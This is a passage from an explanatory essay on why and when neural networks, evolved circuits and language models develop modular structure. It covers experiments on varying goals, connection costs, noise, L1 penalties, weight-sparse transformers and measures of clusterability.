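(a + b − 1)² + (a − b − 1)² = 2(a − 1)² + 2b²

The average error is zero only when a = 1 and b = 0, which is the top row of the identity. Suppose training starts from a = b = 0.5, the solution to the first goal with the smallest weights, and each step moves a and b by 0.1 times the slope of the average error. Every step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to a = 1 and b = 0, so after 20 steps a is 0.994 and b is 0.006. With the original model's penalty on large weights and ε at 0.01, a would settle at 0.99 instead of 1. At least in the linear case, the goals don't have to alternate for training to reach this solution.

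However, the example has no hidden layer, meaning a layer of neurons between the input and the output. With a hidden layer of two neurons, one neuron could carry the first input and the other the second, which would be modular. But one neuron could instead carry the sum of the inputs and the other their difference. Half the sum plus half the difference equals the first input, and half the sum minus half the difference equals the second. So this network would also meet both goals perfectly, although both hidden neurons mix the inputs.

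A penalty on squared weights doesn't favour either design. If the tangled network divides the scaling evenly between its two layers, every weight has a size of about 0.71, and the four squared weights in each layer add up to 2, the same as for the identity. So training on both goals determines what the network computes, but not how the computation is divided among its neurons.

Evolution favored modular logic circuits because they recovered from each change of task sooner than their competitors. Gradient descent usually trains a single network, which has no competitors, and it can change every weight at every step. A non-modular network that needs small changes throughout is therefore at a less obvious disadvantage.

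Network size also affects modularity. Modules in the logic circuits decayed under a fixed goal when selection favoured small circuits even slightly. Large trained networks often have more neurons than their task needs, so merging two modules benefits them less. But spare capacity may also remove a reason to form modules. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another over time, on tasks such as remembering and classifying. Training on more tasks produced more modularity when the size of the network was constrained.

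### An argument for expecting modules

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thought biology gave a reason to expect modules in trained networks. He noted that organisms are modular at many scales. For example, biologists can make bacteria follow a different chemical by swapping a receptor circuit, and can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating particular genes. He took Kashtan and Alon's experiments as evidence that varying goals cause this modularity.

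Wentworth argued that if modules mirror the parts of the environment that vary separately, then any process that optimises a system for the same environment should tend to produce similar modules, whether that process is evolution, deep learning or learning in brains. People who know the environment should then be able to understand what the modules do.

The step from evolution to deep learning is the weakest part of this argument, because it assumes that the differences between the two processes don't matter. The biological part is also uncertain. Wentworth acknowledged he had seen no quantitative evidence that goals in nature vary in the required way, and the comparison of bacterial habitats no longer provides such evidence. He also wanted a more formal version of the theory that would make testable predictions.

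A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, proposed calling a change from one goal to another modular if one network does well on the first goal, another does well on the second, and the two have identical weights except inside one module. Kashtan and Alon's two goals meet this definition because the circuits for them can be identical except in the module that combines the two XORs.

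A reader pointed out that this definition is too broad. Suppose a large network needs only a tenth of its weights to do a task. One could call that tenth a module and replace all of it for the second goal, leaving the idle weights unchanged, so switching between any two goals would count as a modular change. The team accepted the objection. It is most serious for networks with a lot of spare capacity, which the team had chosen to consider first.

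The definition also doesn't explain why training would find the modular network. The team's answer was that a modular network has less to change when the task switches. If the module contains a tenth of the weights, recovering from a switch means searching a tenth as many dimensions. They guessed that when gradient descent is already near a good solution, training time scales somewhere between the square root of the number of weights and the number itself. If so, the modular network would recover about three to ten times faster.

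The team also tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment with a genetic algorithm. They found no modules under either a fixed or a switching goal, even when they varied the mutation rate, population size and selection method. They didn't copy the original procedure exactly or attempt the logic circuits, so this doesn't refute the 2005 results. But if the effect is as general as the theory implies, it should still appear after small changes to the set-up.

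One explanation they considered is that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours networks fine-tuned for that switch, whether or not they are modular. They proposed a different test, which uses a large set of goals that share the same sub-goals and never repeats a goal.

### Tests with digits and arithmetic

Someone who read about the project informally tested varying goals with gradient descent. Two networks received images of two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. One was trained on the fixed goal of outputting x + y, while the other had to output ax + by, where a and b were random nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every 10 passes through the data. Training lasted 100 passes, and a and b were both 1 for the last 10, so both networks finished on the same task.

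A modular network would identify each digit separately and combine the results at the end, so replacing one digit should leave many neurons' activity unchanged. The tester replaced one digit, measured how much the network's activity changed, and divided that change by the typical size of the activity. The result was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the varying goal, over about four runs of each. Once or twice, the network with the varying goal failed to learn anything.

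The tester wasn't satisfied with this measure, which could be misleading. If varying the goal added constant activity that didn't depend on either digit, the ratio would fall even if the neurons had not become more specialised. The layer before the output had only two neurons. It had to preserve both digits to compute ax + by as a and b changed, but it could do so with one neuron carrying x + y and the other x − y, as in the tangled network above. Varying the goal changed something, since the ratio fell by about a fifth, but it may not have produced modules.

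In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) ran a larger and more careful experiment with several fixed goals at once. They trained networks to apply five rules to two binary numbers, a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The networks had three hidden layers of 300 neurons each and no built-in divisions. The last rule reuses operations from the others, so the tasks share sub-goals.

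The researchers estimated how much removing each weight would change the output for each rule. From these estimates they calculated a score, M, which is higher when the important weights each matter mostly for one rule. Training on related rules was not enough by itself to produce strong specialisation. After 5,000 passes through the data, the median scores for the three layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 over 30 runs. When the researchers added a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, the score for the deepest layer rose as high as 0.88.

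Even so, the networks trained without the penalty were not completely tangled. Shi and colleagues extracted a subnetwork for each rule by keeping the quarter of the weights in each layer that mattered most for it. To compute a(a + b) without retraining, they fed the addition subnetwork's output and the original a into the multiplication subnetwork. This also worked in networks trained without the penalty, although their subnetworks were much larger and more diffuse. Each subnetwork evidently did something reusable, even though many of its weights also served other rules.

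The five rules stayed the same throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show what switching between them would add. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* comes closer to testing this. Its recurrent networks became more modular when they learned many tasks, or learned tasks incrementally, than when they learned only one. Kashtan and Alon compared a fixed goal, goals that recombine the same sub-goals, and unrelated goals. That comparison would be the most useful, but nobody seems to have made it thoroughly yet for networks trained by gradient descent.

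### When a network ignores a useful division

A task can have an obvious modular solution that gradient descent doesn't find. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) proved this for a family of simple tasks and networks. In one of their examples, an agent has to reach one of eight objects, which differ in size, shape and colour. The input gives these three features and a number unique to the object. The output consists of left or right turns, each depending on one feature, and a memorised behaviour that is different for every object.

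The network can get the turns right by working them out from the features, which would also give the right turns for objects it wasn't trained on, or by memorising them for each numbered object. Working them out needs much less data. Three randomly chosen examples have a 57% chance of being enough to work out how all three features relate to the turns, and four have a 91% chance. The unique numbers give no information about new objects, so a network that memorises has to be trained on all eight.

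Jarvis and colleagues call a network systematic if its turns depend only on the features and the features affect only the turns. They studied linear networks with a hidden layer, for which they could calculate the whole course of training. Gradient descent first learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs. In these tasks, the strongest correlation involves the features and the unique numbers together, because each number always occurs with the same features. An undivided network therefore never becomes systematic on any task in the family.

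This is a strict standard. If the input contains each object's number once, at the same strength as the features, one can calculate that a fully trained network takes eight ninths of each turn from the features and one ninth from the number. The network mostly uses the sensible route, through the features, but doesn't separate it from the route through the number.

Dividing the network in advance made it systematic only when one part received the features and produced the turns, while the other received the unique numbers and produced the memorised behaviour. Giving the turns and the memorised behaviour separate hidden layers wasn't enough, because both layers still received the numbers. The benefit also disappeared if any of the memorised outputs were grouped with the turns.

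The researchers then trained ordinary non-linear networks on images of three handwritten digits that form a number from 0 to 999. The networks had to identify each digit and also pick the whole number from 1,000 labels. One network shared all its layers between the two tasks, while the other was split into two parallel streams, each with half as many filters (small pattern detectors). Over ten runs, only the split network identified the individual digits in new images with almost no error. In the shared network, the error on individual digits could not fall very low until the error on whole numbers had also fallen.

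Recognising a whole number involves recognising its digits, so the two tasks share sub-goals in a sense. But training on 1,000 unrelated labels doesn't reward a network for reusing what it knows about a 7 when the 7 appears in a different number. The result therefore doesn't so much contradict the theory of varying goals as show that sharing an input and a subject isn't enough to produce modules. Sparse connections might help, and Jarvis and colleagues suggest testing them.

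### How the form of the input matters

Separate groups of neurons do sometimes emerge without built-in divisions. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied tasks in which the correct rule depends on the context. For example, a shopper choosing from the same fruit should pick ripe pieces to eat now but less ripe ones to eat later in the week.

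Their networks had one hidden layer. The input described three relevant features, one of two contexts and, in most runs, four irrelevant features. Each task assigned every combination of the relevant features to one of two categories, using a different random rule in each context. The researchers varied the number of tasks from 1 to 20 and trained each network on all of its tasks in both contexts.

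They also varied the form of the input. At the low-dimensional extreme, each feature had its own dimension, so ripeness and size, for example, were separate numbers. At the high-dimensional extreme, each dimension responded to a particular combination of features and context.

With low-dimensional inputs, the hidden neurons formed groups, one active mainly in the first context and another mainly in the second, whether the network learned one task or ten. No such groups formed with fully mixed inputs, for either number of tasks. The form of the input therefore mattered much more than the number of tasks for this kind of modularity, which Johnston and Fusi call explicit modularity.

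They also looked for what they call implicit modularity. In an implicitly modular network, individual neurons take part in both contexts, but each context uses its own directions of activity across the hidden layer, at right angles to those of the other. This is an explicitly modular design that has been rotated. The network whose hidden neurons carried a sum and a difference is a small example, because its two inputs affect the hidden layer in directions at right angles to each other. Networks with highly mixed inputs became implicitly modular once they had enough tasks to learn. Only networks with highly mixed inputs and few tasks had neither kind of modularity.

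Low-dimensional inputs tend to produce separate groups because a neuron that adds up weighted features can't apply opposite rules in two contexts. The hidden layer has to separate the cases first. Separating them by context always works, while each additional task rules out some of the other ways. With highly mixed inputs, combinations such as "ripe, for eating now" already have their own dimensions, so the hidden layer doesn't need to separate anything.

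For inputs between the two extremes, the outcome depended on which part of the input was easier to learn from. Johnston and Fusi trained some networks on only the separate features and others on only the mixed part. Explicit modules began to disappear at about the point where networks learned faster from the mixed part than from the separate features. Adding irrelevant features slowed learning from the mixed part, so modules persisted over a wider range of inputs.

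Modules had benefits similar to those in the logic circuits. Networks with modules learned a third context quickly if its rules matched those of a context they already knew. When the rules were new, the networks with fully mixed inputs and no modules learned faster.

The revised version, *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), extends the conclusion from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour more generally. That conclusion is hard to apply to a large network, however, because training also shapes the input each layer receives from the one before. Those inputs could be low-dimensional in one part of the network and highly mixed in another.

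Modularity also depends on the statistics of the data. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations* (2024) presents a theory in which two correlated variables can still end up in separate neurons, provided that their values are spread widely enough over the possible combinations. For example, height and weight are correlated, but there are tall, light people and short, heavy ones. A network that only ever saw tall, heavy people and short, light ones would be much less likely to represent height and weight separately.

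### Networks that learn many tasks

In 2019, neuroscientists trained single recurrent networks on a larger set of 20 tasks, of the kind used in laboratory studies of memory and decision making. Groups of neurons came to specialise in different cognitive processes, although nothing in the design assigned these roles. A network could often perform one task by recombining the instructions for others. The specialisation was incomplete, because the networks also developed neurons that respond to mixtures of tasks, much like neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex.

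*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* reports that such networks reuse dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns of activity that each carry out a particular computation, such as holding a value in memory. For example, tasks that involved remembering a direction all used the same ring attractor, a circle of stable states in which each point stands for one direction. The motifs corresponded to the sub-tasks that the training tasks had in common, and the networks could rearrange the motifs to learn new tasks quickly.

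This is the best evidence so far that gradient descent can turn shared sub-goals into shared parts. These parts, or motifs, are patterns of behaviour over time, like Verd and colleagues' modules in the fly embryo, and they need not belong to separate neurons. In networks whose neurons' activity could not go below zero, distinct clusters of neurons carried out the motifs, and damaging one cluster harmed some tasks but not others.

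The restriction on activity probably matters because it allows neurons to be inactive. *Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* notes that networks of this kind can switch off whole regions of a hidden layer without any explicit pressure to form modules. A rotated design like the sum and difference is also harder to build when activity can't be negative, because the difference is often negative. Even where functional groups form, their wiring doesn't have to be clustered. *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks* contrasts these networks with the human brain, which has both functional and anatomical modules.

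### Tasks in sequence

If modules protect old skills from new ones, they could arise for that reason when a network learns tasks in sequence. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, tested how much protection modules give. They trained networks on task A, then task B, then A again.

In each task, a network had to learn where six plants belonged on a circular dial in summer and in winter. A fixed angle separated each plant's two positions. Task B had new plants, and its angle was the same as task A's, slightly different or very different. The researchers compared a single recurrent network of 50 neurons to two separate modules of 25 neurons, one for each task, which shared only an output layer. They used 305 training schedules from an earlier experiment with people.

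They also multiplied the initial weights by a factor ranging from 0.001 to 2. With large initial weights, a network can learn a task without changing its internal activity much, and that activity stays high-dimensional. With very small initial weights, the network has to build up its activity almost from nothing, and that activity becomes low-dimensional.

Both kinds of network learned A and B almost perfectly. When the initial weights were large, the single network retained task A about as well as the modular one. When the initial weights were small, learning a very different task B disrupted what the single network had learned about A but left the modular network largely unaffected. Modules were therefore most useful when the tasks were dissimilar and the network's activity was low-dimensional. As Korte and colleagues acknowledge, changing the initial weights also affects training in other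 ways, so dimensionality may not be the whole explanation.

The researchers built these modules in, so the experiment shows when modules are useful but not whether training would create them. In an evolving population, a lineage that forgets less can leave more descendants. Gradient descent on task B, however, lowers only the error on that task and does nothing to preserve performance on task A. Reduced forgetting could therefore lead to modules only if something outside training selected for it, such as engineers who kept the networks that forgot least.

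### Whether next-word prediction is a varying goal

Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a very large body of text. The experiments above used small networks and simple tasks, so we can only infer whether predicting text counts as a modularly varying goal.

There is a good case that language models train on varied tasks with shared parts, since each passage is a slightly different problem. A French text about chemistry requires knowledge of French and chemistry, while an English one requires the same chemistry but a different grammar. A model that learned every combination from scratch would need far more examples than one that reused the parts. New combinations also keep appearing, much as in the test the AI Safety Camp team proposed, so a model can't do well by specializing in a few of them.

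But the goal hardly changes. The measure of error stays the same, and texts in different languages and on different subjects arrive shuffled together. Kashtan and Alon's circuits had to change after every switch because their two goals conflicted. In a language model, the preceding words usually indicate the kind of text, so the model can learn all the combinations at once, and no part of it needs to be easy to rewire. Developers do change the goal later, for example when they train a model to follow instructions, but they do so only a few times, whereas Kashtan and Alon switched goals every 20 generations.

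The sub-goals of language are also less separate than two XORs. The next word may depend on grammar, subject and tone at once. Some text, like the turns in Jarvis and colleagues' task, can be predicted in two ways. A model might complete a proverb because the ending makes sense or because it has memorised the sentence, and training favours any mixture of the two that lowers the error.

Next-word prediction is more like the case of Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's gene networks, which became modular under constant selection, but only when their patterns shared a part. Johnston and Fusi's networks also learned all their contexts together, and they divided into groups of neurons only when the input had the right form.

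Because text is so varied, there is good reason to expect a language model to reuse what it learns about French or chemistry in many contexts. This variety is a much weaker reason to expect French and chemistry to have their own neurons, since a network can represent them as different patterns of activity across the same neurons.

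## Costs on connections and activity as a source of modules

A cost on connections can cause a network to keep its computations on separate neurons, whereas varied tasks mostly don't. With such a cost, a connection lasts only if it improves performance by more than it costs. Connections between parts that work on unrelated sub-tasks usually contribute least, so they tend to disappear first, leaving modules. A cost on activity can have a similar effect by reducing neurons' responses to inputs that don't matter for their task.

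### Connection costs in evolving networks

A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a long one delays the signal. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience, suggested in the 19th century that reducing wiring might produce modules as a side effect. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested this idea in simulated evolution.

They used a version of Kashtan and Alon's retina task, with the fixed goal of detecting whether both sides of the image contain an object. In 50 runs, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible images a network classified correctly. In another 50, it also favoured a lower connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with each neuron placed where it minimised that sum. Performance still mattered more, because the algorithm used the cost only a quarter of the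 time.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q (raw modularity of the wiring) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a neuron that solves each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Images classified correctly (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

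The first four rows describe the networks after 25,000 generations. For the last two, the researchers took networks that had reached perfect performance and gave them the other goal.

The rise in Q is the weakest of these results. Clune and colleagues found that networks with low connection costs tend to have a higher Q even when they are random. They also found that the cost raised Q on a task with no separate parts (detecting whether any four pixels are on). The second and third rows are better evidence because they show that many of the networks divided the work between left and right, matching the structure of the task.

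To find out why selection for performance alone didn't produce modules, the researchers searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at almost every combination, including high cost with low modularity, so selecting only for performance does not push a population away from high-cost, non-modular networks. Among the perfect networks with lower connection costs, lower cost went with higher modularity.

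Modules also evolved when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length, and when the positions of the inputs were shuffled. With a connection cost, networks under a fixed goal became about as modular as networks under varying goals at their most effective, and combining the two produced even more modularity. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that networks with a connection cost also arranged their modules in a hierarchy when the task had one, while networks without the cost did not.

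However, a connection cost favours modules only if the good design with the lowest connection cost is modular. For one of Kashtan and colleagues' logic goals, the smallest circuit wasn't modular. The circuits were built from NAND gates with two inputs each, so the smallest circuit also had the fewest connections.

It isn't clear which case is more typical of living things. Clune and colleagues say that the strongest evidence of selection to reduce connection costs comes from blood vessels and nervous systems. Gene networks have no wires, so the costs of their connections are more speculative. For example, an extra regulator needs its own binding site on the DNA, where room is limited.

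### Whether modular networks perform better

Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with a cost on connections performed better because they had fewer connections to get right and because mutations in a modular network do less widespread damage. This makes a good modular design easier to find, but the best non-modular design could still perform as well or better.

In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh (2016) notes that several studies had found modular networks often weren't the most efficient, even for tasks with several parts. Tosh and a colleague had earlier compared fixed designs. Modular networks of 25 neurons performed worse than one of two non-modular alternatives, while modular networks of 145 neurons performed slightly better than both.

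If large modular networks perform better, selection for performance might be enough to produce them. Tosh tested this by letting the connections of the 145-neuron networks evolve as well. The networks had to respond to 100 of 256 input patterns and ignore the rest. They lost about half of the 4,608 possible connections between the input and hidden layers, but the remaining wiring was no more modular than expected by chance. Changing the mutation rates, the task or the size of the network didn't make them modular either. The evolved networks also performed worse than the fixed modular ones of the same size, so they had probably got stuck at designs that no small change could improve.

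Larger changes, such as duplicating a whole network, can also produce modules. Tosh started with one small trained network, duplicated it, let the copies adapt, and repeated this until there were 16 modules. Performance generally improved as modules were added, which shows that this method can work, although it assumes that whole modules can be duplicated intact.

Tosh's networks were not penalized for their connections, so these results don't contradict those of Clune and colleagues. Tosh's results do suggest that better performance alone is often not enough to make networks modular, even when a modular design would perform best.

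### Mutations that multiply

Weak connections can also remain weak because of the way mutations change them. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, compared mutations that add a random number to the strength of an interaction with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Most simulations of evolution use addition, but the researchers argue that multiplication is more realistic. The strength of a protein's binding to DNA depends exponentially on the energy of the bonds between them, so a mutation that changes this energy by a certain amount multiplies the binding strength.

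Their simplest model has two strengths, x and y, which should add up to 1. When mutations added random numbers to the strengths, the population spread out along the whole line of solutions. It gathered near the two ends, where either x or y is almost zero, when mutations multiplied the strengths instead. Multiplying hardly changes a strength that is already close to zero. For example, a mutation that multiplies a strength by 1.1 raises 0.5 by 0.05 but raises 0.01 by only 0.001.

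They then evolved a system with two layers of interactions, in which signals affect regulatory proteins and these proteins affect genes. The layers were represented by matrices A and B, whose product AB had to equal a goal matrix. When the goal was the identity matrix, so that each signal had to affect only its own gene, A could be any invertible matrix as long as B was its inverse. Almost all of these solutions are tangled, with each signal affecting many proteins and each protein affecting many genes. Mutations that added numbers to the matrix entries led to tangled solutions with near-perfect fitness, while mutations that multiplied the entries led to nearly diagonal matrices. The nearly diagonal matrices evolved without a cost on connections or a changing goal.

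The goal also had to be modular for modules to evolve. When every signal had to affect every gene, mutations that multiplied connection strengths brought as many strengths to zero as the goal allowed, but the remaining connections didn't form modules. When selection was too strict, populations stayed stuck at non-modular solutions. Mutations that added to connection strengths could also produce sparse solutions if strengths couldn't be negative, because the unwanted effects of cross-links then couldn't cancel out.

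A bias towards losing connections isn't necessarily enough to produce modules. When Clune and colleagues made mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, networks selected only for performance didn't end up with fewer connections or become modular. This may be because their connection strengths were whole numbers, so a connection couldn't weaken gradually and stay near zero.

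Gradient descent changes weights by addition, so it lacks this built-in tendency for small weights to stay small. It needs some other pressure to reach the modular solution.

### Penalties on weights

Engineers can add a penalty on connections or activity to the error that training reduces. The penalty's exact form matters a great deal, as in the earlier example of a linear network that copies two inputs through two hidden neurons. The network can keep the inputs separate or carry their sum and difference, which amounts to rotating them by 45 degrees in the first layer and rotating them back in the second.

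| | Weights in each layer | Sum of squares per layer | Sum of absolute values per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed neurons | 0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 2 | 2.83 |

As before, a penalty on squared weights is the same for both designs, because a rotation never changes the sum of the squares. A penalty on absolute values, usually called an L1 penalty, is lower for separate neurons. For a rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the absolute values add up to 2(cos θ + sin θ). A 10-degree rotation raises the sum from 2 to 2.32, so the penalty discourages even a small amount of mixing.

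The two penalties also affect weak connections differently. Suppose that increasing a weight w from zero lowers the error by 0.01 per unit. With a penalty of 0.05w², the best value of w is 0.1, so the connection remains but is weak. With a penalty of 0.05 times the absolute value of w, any increase raises the penalty by more than it lowers the error, so the best value is exactly zero.

Shi and colleagues compared two penalties in networks trained on five arithmetic rules. An L1 penalty produced small subnetworks that each performed their own rule almost as well as the full network. A penalty on squared weights of the same nominal strength left much larger subnetworks, which performed their rules less well and were less specialised in the deeper layers. The L1 penalty had little effect on specialisation in the first hidden layer, perhaps because all five rules start from the same two numbers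 and can share the early steps.

An L1 penalty doesn't always produce wiring that researchers would call modular, though. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025), linear networks copied four inputs through 32 hidden neurons. With an L1 penalty, the wiring became sparse, but the researchers classified it as non-modular. Their measure detects groups of neurons with similar inputs, which may partly explain why the result differs from the two-neuron example. An L1 penalty is smaller when an input goes through one neuron than when several share it, so there may be few groups to find.

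### Noise and the cost of activity

Qian and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether noise like that in real neurons would make artificial networks modular. Real neurons fire irregularly, and the firing of more active neurons tends to vary more. In a Poisson process, a common model of this behaviour, the variance equals the mean.

One experiment trained a network with four inputs and four outputs to compute each output as a different random function of its own input. The network could therefore solve the task with four separate streams, although its three hidden layers were fully connected at the start. During training, the experimenters added random noise to each hidden neuron's activity. Afterward, they grouped the neurons in each layer by which neurons fed into them.

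Without noise, or with noise of a constant size, the networks learned to mix the inputs and separate them again later. When the variance of the noise was proportional to a neuron's activity, as in a Poisson process, or to the square of its activity, the wiring split into four groups, one for each input.

The researchers explained this by calculating how much error the noise adds. For a single hidden layer, the additional error is proportional to:

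sum over outgoing connections of w² · |h|^α

w is the weight of a connection from a hidden neuron and h is that neuron's activity. The exponent α is 0 for noise of constant size, 1 for Poisson-like noise and 2 when the noise variance grows with the square of activity. If α is 0, the activity drops out and leaves the sum of squared weights, which doesn't distinguish between separate and mixed neurons.

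In the two-neuron example, each hidden neuron's squared outgoing weights add up to 1 in both designs, so the error added by Poisson-like noise depends only on total activity. For the input (1, 0), total activity is 1 in the separate design and 1.41 in the mixed design. For the input (1, 1), the totals are 2 and 1.41, so the mixed design does better. A linear network should therefore separate its inputs if they are rarely active together. When Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with Poisson-like noise and only one active input at a time, it became modular.

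In the main experiment, all four inputs were usually active at once, and the modules depended instead on the neurons being non-linear. The neurons passed on positive signals in full but reduced negative ones to a tenth of their size. A linear network that copied four inputs did not separate into modules, even when the variance of the noise grew with the square of activity. Modules were also weaker with neurons whose activity plateaus when the input is large.

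The effect is easier to understand if activity can't go below zero. Suppose two inputs vary independently between 0 and 1. If each input has its own neuron, the average total activity is 1. In the mixed design, one neuron carries 0.71 times the sum of the inputs and the other carries 0.71 times their difference. Because the difference can be as low as −1, the second neuron needs a constant 0.71 added to its activity to keep it from going below zero. The average total is then 1.41.

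If the two inputs were always equal, their difference would always be zero, so the constant would be unnecessary and the mixed design would need an average activity of only 0.71. But if the inputs were nearly always equal and occasionally took the values 0 and 1, the second neuron would still need the full constant. The earlier example of height and weight relies on the same reasoning. Dorrell and colleagues work out the exact conditions in a theory of networks with non-negative activity and an energy cost.

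Adding the noise error to the training objective as a penalty also produced modules, without any actual noise. The penalty worked even when the task required some mixing. If two inputs had to be combined before the curves were applied, the network combined them in the first layer and kept the streams separate afterwards. If the outputs of the curves had to be combined instead, the network kept the streams separate until the last layer.

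Modularity had a drawback here as well, since stronger noise made the wiring more modular but increased the error on new examples. The penalty also needed a lot of data, because a network needs enough examples to learn that changing one input does not affect the other outputs. The number of examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate streams, which would be a serious problem for a task with hundreds of parts.

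Dropout also promoted modular wiring in this experiment, since switching off an active neuron disturbs the network more than switching off a nearly silent one. In Lange and colleagues' networks, dropout had produced clusters of nearly identical neurons, but the task here had four separate streams that such clusters could match.

### Language models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested a much stricter limit on connections. They trained small language models on Python code. Like most current language models, these were transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which copy information from earlier parts of a text to later ones, and layers of ordinary neurons.

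After each training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. It gradually reduced the number it kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could still connect to many others, but it could keep only a few of those connections.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activity. Among models that predicted code equally well overall, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models, in which almost all weights are nonzero.

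One of the tasks was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit had nine connections between 12 nodes, where a node is a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information. It works in three steps:

1. One early neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
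2. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
3. The copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Ablating only the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the models relied on them. One circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. It judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. A long list should dilute that average, and the model did close nested lists incorrectly when they were long. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method.

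These circuits can be explained well in terms of their components, but they aren't isolated modules. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. In the nested-list circuit, six channels have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be difficult to trace without already knowing which task to look for. In more complicated tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work.

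There are other reasons for caution. The researchers picked three circuits to study closely because those circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Their test was also fairly lenient, because it held the rest of the network at its average activity. Replacing that activity with values from other texts would be stricter, and in early experiments it was much harder to find circuits that passed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later study, supports the general result at a finer scale, finding that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, unlike those in dense models.

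For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. They concluded that this method is unlikely ever to produce a model as capable as the best dense ones.

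### Whether ordinary models face these costs

Large language models are usually trained under little pressure of this kind. Weight decay, the standard restraint on their weights, shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. In simple gradient descent, this is the same as penalising squared weights, so it doesn't favour separate neurons over mixed ones.

The hardware doesn't favor sparse wiring either. A brain has to build and maintain every connection, but a graphics chip multiplies whole blocks of weights at once and runs almost no faster if a few scattered ones are zero. Gao and colleagues report that the H100, a widely used chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second with its circuits for multiplying dense blocks and about 60 trillion with the rest. A program that skips the zeros often has to use the slower circuits, so it can take longer than one that multiplies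 them.

Some large models save computation by leaving parts of the network idle. In a mixture-of-experts model, each word or part of a word passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. But engineers build in the boundaries between the experts, and almost all the weights within each expert are nonzero. Training determines what each expert does, and an expert may not specialise in a subject such as chemistry.

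## How far large language models divide by task

Ordinary training does little to make a large language model use separate neurons for separate tasks, but its neurons may specialise anyway. Researchers first looked for such specialisation in much smaller networks, and their findings depended on whether they examined the wiring or the tasks.

### Earlier searches for modules

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues divided each network's neurons into 12 groups, keeping the connection weight between groups as low as possible. For each group, they calculated the share of its neurons' connection weight that led outside the group, then added up the 12 shares. A network made of 12 unconnected groups would score 0. If the groups were arbitrary and equally large, about eleven-twelfths of each group's weight would lead outside it, for a score of about 11.

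Networks for recognising digits and clothes scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training. Training nearly always lowered the score, and removing 90% of the weights towards the end of training usually lowered it further. Like Q, these scores need a baseline, so the researchers also scored copies of the networks with the weights shuffled within each layer. Six large image classifiers were reliably more clustered than 99 out of 100 of their shuffled copies. A mid-sized classifier usually wasn't, unless its training had included dropout and the removal of most weights. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

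Filan and colleagues also tested whether a task with two separate parts produces more clustered wiring. They trained some networks to output the last digit of the sum of two different digits shown side by side, which the networks could do by processing each half of the image separately. They trained others to identify a digit from two examples of it. The networks trained to add were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies, but their raw clustering scores were no better.

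In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead started with one part of a task and looked for the weights a trained network needs to do it. They froze the network's weights and trained a mask that keeps or removes each one. They reasoned that a modular network should use different weights for different operations, and the same weights whenever it repeats an operation.

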